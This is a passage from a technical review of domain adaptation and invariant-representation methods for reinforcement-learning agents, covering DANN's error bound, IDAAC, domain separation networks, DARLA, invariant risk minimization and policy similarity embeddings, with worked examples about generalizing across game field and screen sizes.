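Zhao and colleagues also prove a general bound for tasks with two possible answers:

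ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target, Y stands for the correct answers, and Z for the encoder's features. The Jensen–Shannon distance d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the answers differ between domains at least as much as the features do. If the features carry no information about the domain, d(Z_S, Z_T) is 0, and ε_S and ε_T cannot both be 0 unless each answer is correct equally often in both domains.

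A longer field can create such a difference. If the agent must jump once in 20 decisions on a short field and once in 40 on a long one, "jump" is correct 5% of the time on the short field and 2.5% on the long one. By the bound, the agent's error rates on the two fields must then add up to at least 0.16%. Counting jumps directly gives a stronger bound. An agent whose features have the same distribution on both fields must jump equally often on both, so its error rates add up to at least 5% − 2.5% = 2.5%. If it jumps as often as the short field requires, it makes one wrong decision in 40 on the long field, which is one per episode and may be enough to lose.

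Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their numerical example, both answers are equally common in each domain, so the bound is 0 although the error rates add to 1. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when the distributions of answers differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that hiding the domain is too strict a requirement when domains partly overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on the source does better.

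The experimental evidence for harm is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on pairs of digit datasets, accuracy on the target rose quickly and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The theory predicts this, since the digit frequencies differed between the datasets. But Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar, slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it became much worse when they switched off the domain classifier. A decline on the target can therefore be ordinary overfitting, which the domain classifier may even reduce.

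### An adversary for agents

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use an adversary to hide how far an episode has progressed. They start from two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal on the right. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The opening screens show the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and the right action in both is to move right. But if each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 1%, the opening screen of the shorter level is worth about 7.9 points and that of the longer level about 6.1.

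To estimate these values, a network has to recognise the level, and the background is the easiest clue. PPO agents usually use most of the same network for the value estimate and the policy, so the policy also learns to depend on the background. When Raileanu and Fergus increased the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000, PPO's value estimates got worse while its scores on new levels got better, which is consistent with this explanation.

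Their first remedy, DAAC, uses separate networks for the value and the policy. A policy network trained alone learns poorly, so DAAC also trains it to predict each action's advantage, which depends less on the length of the level. The full method, IDAAC, adds a discriminator that receives the features of two observations from one episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. The encoder learns to minimize

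−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D),

which is lowest, at about 0.69, when D is one half. At D = 0.9 it is about 1.20. The discriminator never has to name the level, but features that conceal the order of events also conceal how many steps remain.

On new Procgen levels, IDAAC scored 163.7% of PPO's score and DAAC scored 162.3%, each with a standard deviation of about 6 points over ten runs. Nearly all of IDAAC's improvement therefore comes from the separate networks and the advantage prediction, which DAAC also has. A version that predicted the advantage with a single shared network did worse than DAAC, so separating the networks matters too.

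The Ninja example resembles a grid enlargement, because a longer level changes the value of a screen without changing the best action there. But the test does not isolate length, and its new levels are not systematically longer, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. Raileanu and Fergus expect the adversary to help mainly in games with a goal, a partial view and episodes of varying length. It may not help in a game with a time limit, where the number of steps left can determine whether a detour is worth the risk.

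### Shared and private features

Instead of discarding what is particular to a domain, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, store it separately. A shared encoder processes pictures from both domains, and each domain also has a private encoder. A decoder has to redraw the picture from the shared and private features together, while the label predictor receives only the shared ones. Training minimizes

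L_task + α × L_recon + β × L_difference + γ × L_similarity.

L_recon measures errors in the redrawn picture. L_similarity penalizes shared features that reveal the domain, and can use DANN's domain classifier to do this. L_difference multiplies each shared feature by each private feature, adds up the products over a batch of pictures and squares each sum. If a shared feature has the values 1, 1, −1, −1 on four pictures and a private one has 1, −1, 1, −1, the sum is 0 and there is no penalty. If the private feature duplicated the shared one exactly, the sum would be 4 and the penalty 16.

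This penalty detects only simple duplication. A shared feature with values −1, 0, 1 and a private one with values 1, −2, 1 also give a sum of 0, even though the shared feature completely determines the private one.

Bousmalis and colleagues repeated some of Ganin and colleagues' experiments and compared the methods. The figures are the percentage of target examples labeled correctly when DANN's domain classifier supplies the similarity term.

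| Source and target | Ordinary training | DANN | Domain separation | Trained on labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on photographs | 56.6 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 98.7 |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| House numbers to plain digits | 59.2 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 99.5 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 85.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 99.8 |

Separation did better than DANN in all four tests, by 0.2 to 12 points. Bousmalis and colleagues used a small set of labelled target pictures to choose the settings of every method, and such a set would not be available for a game at an unknown size.

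They also assume that the domains differ mainly in noise, resolution, lighting and colour, while position, pose and other geometry are distributed similarly. An image zoom fits this assumption fairly well because it changes the resolution, but changing the proportions or enlarging the board breaks it by changing the geometry. If board size ended up among the private features, the part of the network that chooses the action would not receive it. Zhao and colleagues extend their bound to methods that use a different encoder for each domain, so a private encoder does not avoid the problem when the answers are distributed differently.

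*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out that when there are more than two domains, each needs its own private encoder, and the training objective does not make the private features of different domains differ. These features can therefore contain redundant copies of the same information.

It is also hard to verify that the separation worked. The usual check is to train a small network, called a probe, to predict some property from one set of features. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), which adapts domain separation to medical images paired with experts' annotations, warns that a probe's failure on the private features means little if it also fails on the full set. Likewise, before concluding that the shared features contain no information about screen size, a researcher should confirm that the probe can predict screen size from the shared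 and private features combined.

### One feature for each cause

Disentangling methods aim for a finer separation, in which each feature responds to one property of the scene, such as colour, position or scale, and ignores the others. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent in three stages. The encoder first learns from pictures collected by an agent acting at random, with no rewards. The agent then learns a policy from the fixed encoder's features, and finally plays in a new domain without further training.

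The encoder is a β-VAE, which compresses a picture x into a few numbers z and redraws the picture from them. It maximizes

average of log p(x | z) − β × KL(q(z | x), p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for z departs from a standard one in which the numbers are independent. A β above 1 strengthens the pressure towards independence, but it can also make the encoder drop small details. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers about 0.06% of an 84-by-84 frame, so leaving it out barely affects the redrawn picture but makes the game unplayable. Higgins and colleagues had this problem in some tasks and reduced it by comparing the pictures' features in another network instead of their pixels.

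They report a median improvement of 270% over the baselines in new domains, in tests with a simulated robot arm and DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment. The result depends on using sufficiently varied pictures in the first stage. They name scale as one of the properties a network could separate, but an encoder that has seen only one scale has no examples to learn this from.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

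Locatello and colleagues proved a limit on learning such features from pictures alone, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Suppose a program draws balls whose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two other numbers:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that picked u and v at random and converted them back into s and b would draw the same pictures as the first program, with the same frequencies. A ball with s = 1 and b = 1 is the same as one with u = 1.41 and v = 0. An encoder that outputs size and brightness separately is disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second, and it is impossible to tell from any number of pictures which program drew them.

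The theorem extends this to any distribution with two or more independent factors. Every such distribution has infinitely many equivalent descriptions. The theorem does not rule out disentangling in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that real data has structure the theorem does not account for, and that some networks may naturally tend towards the description a person would choose. But this tendency has to come from the network's design, the data or some form of supervision.

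An agent can get additional evidence from its own actions. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) seeks state variables that an agent can control independently. This criterion could separate the paddle's position from the ball's, but it would not identify the court's height, because no action changes that height during an episode.

Separating features perfectly does not determine which ones the policy will use. Higgins and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that should collect oranges. In the source domain, oranges always appear in blue rooms and apples in red ones, and in the target domain the rooms are swapped. They argue that a policy with separate features for fruit and room can ignore the room. But the policy could also learn to "go for whatever is in the blue room", which earns the same reward in the source domain and is just as easy to express with a separate feature for room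 colour. Agents that work from lists of objects have the same problem with the opponent's height in Pong.

*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes ALDA, a more recent method that adds a memory. ALDA keeps a list of learned values for each feature and replaces the encoder's output with an entry from that list, so the policy receives a familiar value in place of an unfamiliar one. If one feature represented size, this would work for an image zoom, where the agent can safely treat a large picture as a medium one, but it would remove information the agent needs when the right action depends on size.

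### Features with the same best rule everywhere

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses the question of which features to use. It keeps features for which one prediction rule is the best possible in every training domain. In its practical form, it minimizes the sum over all training domains e of

R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²,

where Φ is the network's prediction, R_e is its average error in domain e, and w is a multiplier. If the slope is not zero, scaling the prediction up or down would improve it in that domain, so the rule is not the best one there.

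Suppose an agent in the paddle game has to predict the height y at which the ball will arrive. This height equals b, the prediction from the ball's course, plus a random error, so the best multiplier for b is 1 in every version. The opponent's height o equals y plus a tracking error. If y has a variance of 1 and the tracking error has a variance of 0.25, the best multiplier for o alone is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In a version with a slower opponent, where the tracking error has a variance of 1, it is 1/2 = 0.5. No single multiplier is best in both versions, so the penalty discourages using o. Ordinary training would use o, because it contains some information about the random error that b lacks.

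The method depends on this difference between versions. If the opponent tracked the ball equally well in all of them, the opponent's height would pass the test too. In the jumping game, an agent trained at two sizes could still learn a lookup table with one entry for each size, since that table is the best possible rule at both.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that this weakness is general. In the linear model they analysed, the method can fail to remove domain-specific features unless the training domains outnumber them. For nonlinear models, they showed that it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, which is when the method is least needed.

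In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a common testing procedure for these methods, with seven image collections that vary in features such as drawing style, camera location and rotation. On average, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as invariant risk minimization, DANN and the other methods they tried. This suggests that part of the methods' earlier advantage came from comparisons with weaker baselines, though the methods may still help in some cases.

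A policy method based on invariant risk minimization also did badly on a control task. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) trained linear policies in two versions of a task whose inputs included distractors that predicted the right action only in training. The method solved both training versions but did very poorly with new distractors. The failure is not surprising, because two versions are few by Rosenfeld and colleagues' standard. The comparison also comes from researchers proposing a rival method.

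### Grouping states by future rewards

That rival method builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards now and later. The version used with a fixed policy π defines the distance between states x and y as

d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γ × W(x′, y′).

R is the expected reward under π, and W is the average distance between the next states after matching them as closely as possible. If each action has a certain outcome, W is the distance between the two next states. Colours and backgrounds that have no effect on reward do not change the distance.

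Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), training the encoder so that distances between its features reflect bisimulation distances. Unlike DARLA's encoder, it doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so its training doesn't reward representing irrelevant detail.

In practice, bisimulation features may still represent some domain-specific details. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) added five random numbers to the observations in a simple maze and found that the features captured this noise when it was correlated over time. The paper attributes this to the model that predicts the next state during training, since correlated noise is partly predictable. A screen size that stays fixed throughout an episode is even more predictable, so the same training might retain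 it whether or not it matters to the task. The paper also found that the features mainly capture what the current reward depends on, which makes them less useful if the task changes. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) avoids this dependence on reward by grouping states according to what the agent can control.

Grouping states by their rewards can also put the wrong states together. In the jumping game, each step forward earns one point, so the rewards ahead depend on the distance to the right-hand edge. An agent at column 7 has the same rewards ahead whether the obstacle is at column 25 or 35, and the bisimulation distance between the two situations is 0. But with a jumping distance of 18 pixels, the agent should jump if the obstacle is at column 25 and keep walking if it is at column 35.

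### Grouping states by future actions

Agarwal and colleagues replace the difference in rewards with a difference in the best actions:

d\*(x, y) = DIST(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ × W(x′, y′).

π\* is the best policy, and in the jumping game DIST is 0 if the best actions agree and 1 if they differ. Two states that are both two steps before the jump have a distance of 0, wherever their obstacles stand. If one is two steps before the jump and the other three, the actions differ when the first agent jumps and again when the second does. With γ = 0.99, and counting an agent in the air as walking, the distance is 0.99² + 0.99³, or about 1.95.

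The network then learns features called policy similarity embeddings. For each state in one version of the game, training pulls its features towards those of the closest state in another version, as measured by d\*, and pushes them away from those of the other states. The method requires good policies for all the training versions. Agarwal and colleagues computed the best policies for the jumping game and trained the agent to imitate them. They also found that the embeddings worked nearly as well with d\* computed from policies that chose the wrong action 40% of the time.

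The experiment used 286 versions of the game, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The agent trained on 18 versions and was tested on the other 268. In the "wide" arrangement, the training versions surrounded most of the test versions. In the "narrow" arrangement, the training versions were close together, so the agent had to extrapolate. The table gives the percentage of test versions that each method solved, averaged over 100 runs.

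| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random choice of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding bisimulation to random convolution made the agents worse, as expected from the example at column 7, while adding policy similarity made them much better. How the features were trained also mattered. When Agarwal and colleagues kept d\* but trained the network to match d\* values directly, as in the deep bisimulation method, success in the wide arrangement fell from 87.0% to 17.5%.

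Random placement of the screen also works well in this game, but the designers have to know that position on the screen is irrelevant. A variant in which the agent has to jump over red obstacles and run into green ones shows the risk of relying on such knowledge. Random convolution, which teaches the agent to ignore colour, reduced success on new red obstacles, while policy similarity still distinguished the colours because they require different actions.

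The method also worked on simulated robots with videos playing in the background. Agarwal and colleagues trained with 2 videos and tested with 30 others, comparing agents with and without the embeddings that started from the same pretrained policy. The embeddings raised the score from 709 to 829 on a walking task and from 219 to 282 on a running task, but only from 943 to 962 on an easier reaching task.

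d\* is well suited to changes of size. The distance between a frame and its exact enlargement is 0 if the same directional actions follow from both. The two boards with a ball in row 8 are at least 1 apart because their best actions differ. A state 10 steps before the jump on a longer field matches a state 10 steps before the jump on the short field, regardless of the rewards after the jump.

Agarwal and colleagues varied positions, colours and backgrounds but not sizes, and the other experiments in this section do not isolate size either. The closest guide to what might happen at a size outside the training range is the narrow arrangement, where even the best agents succeeded mainly on versions close to the training ones. The metric defines which states belong together at any size, but the encoder still has to recognise them in a picture larger than any in training. Some states may also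 have no match. If the longest approach in training was 20 steps, for example, a state 30 steps before the jump has no counterpart.
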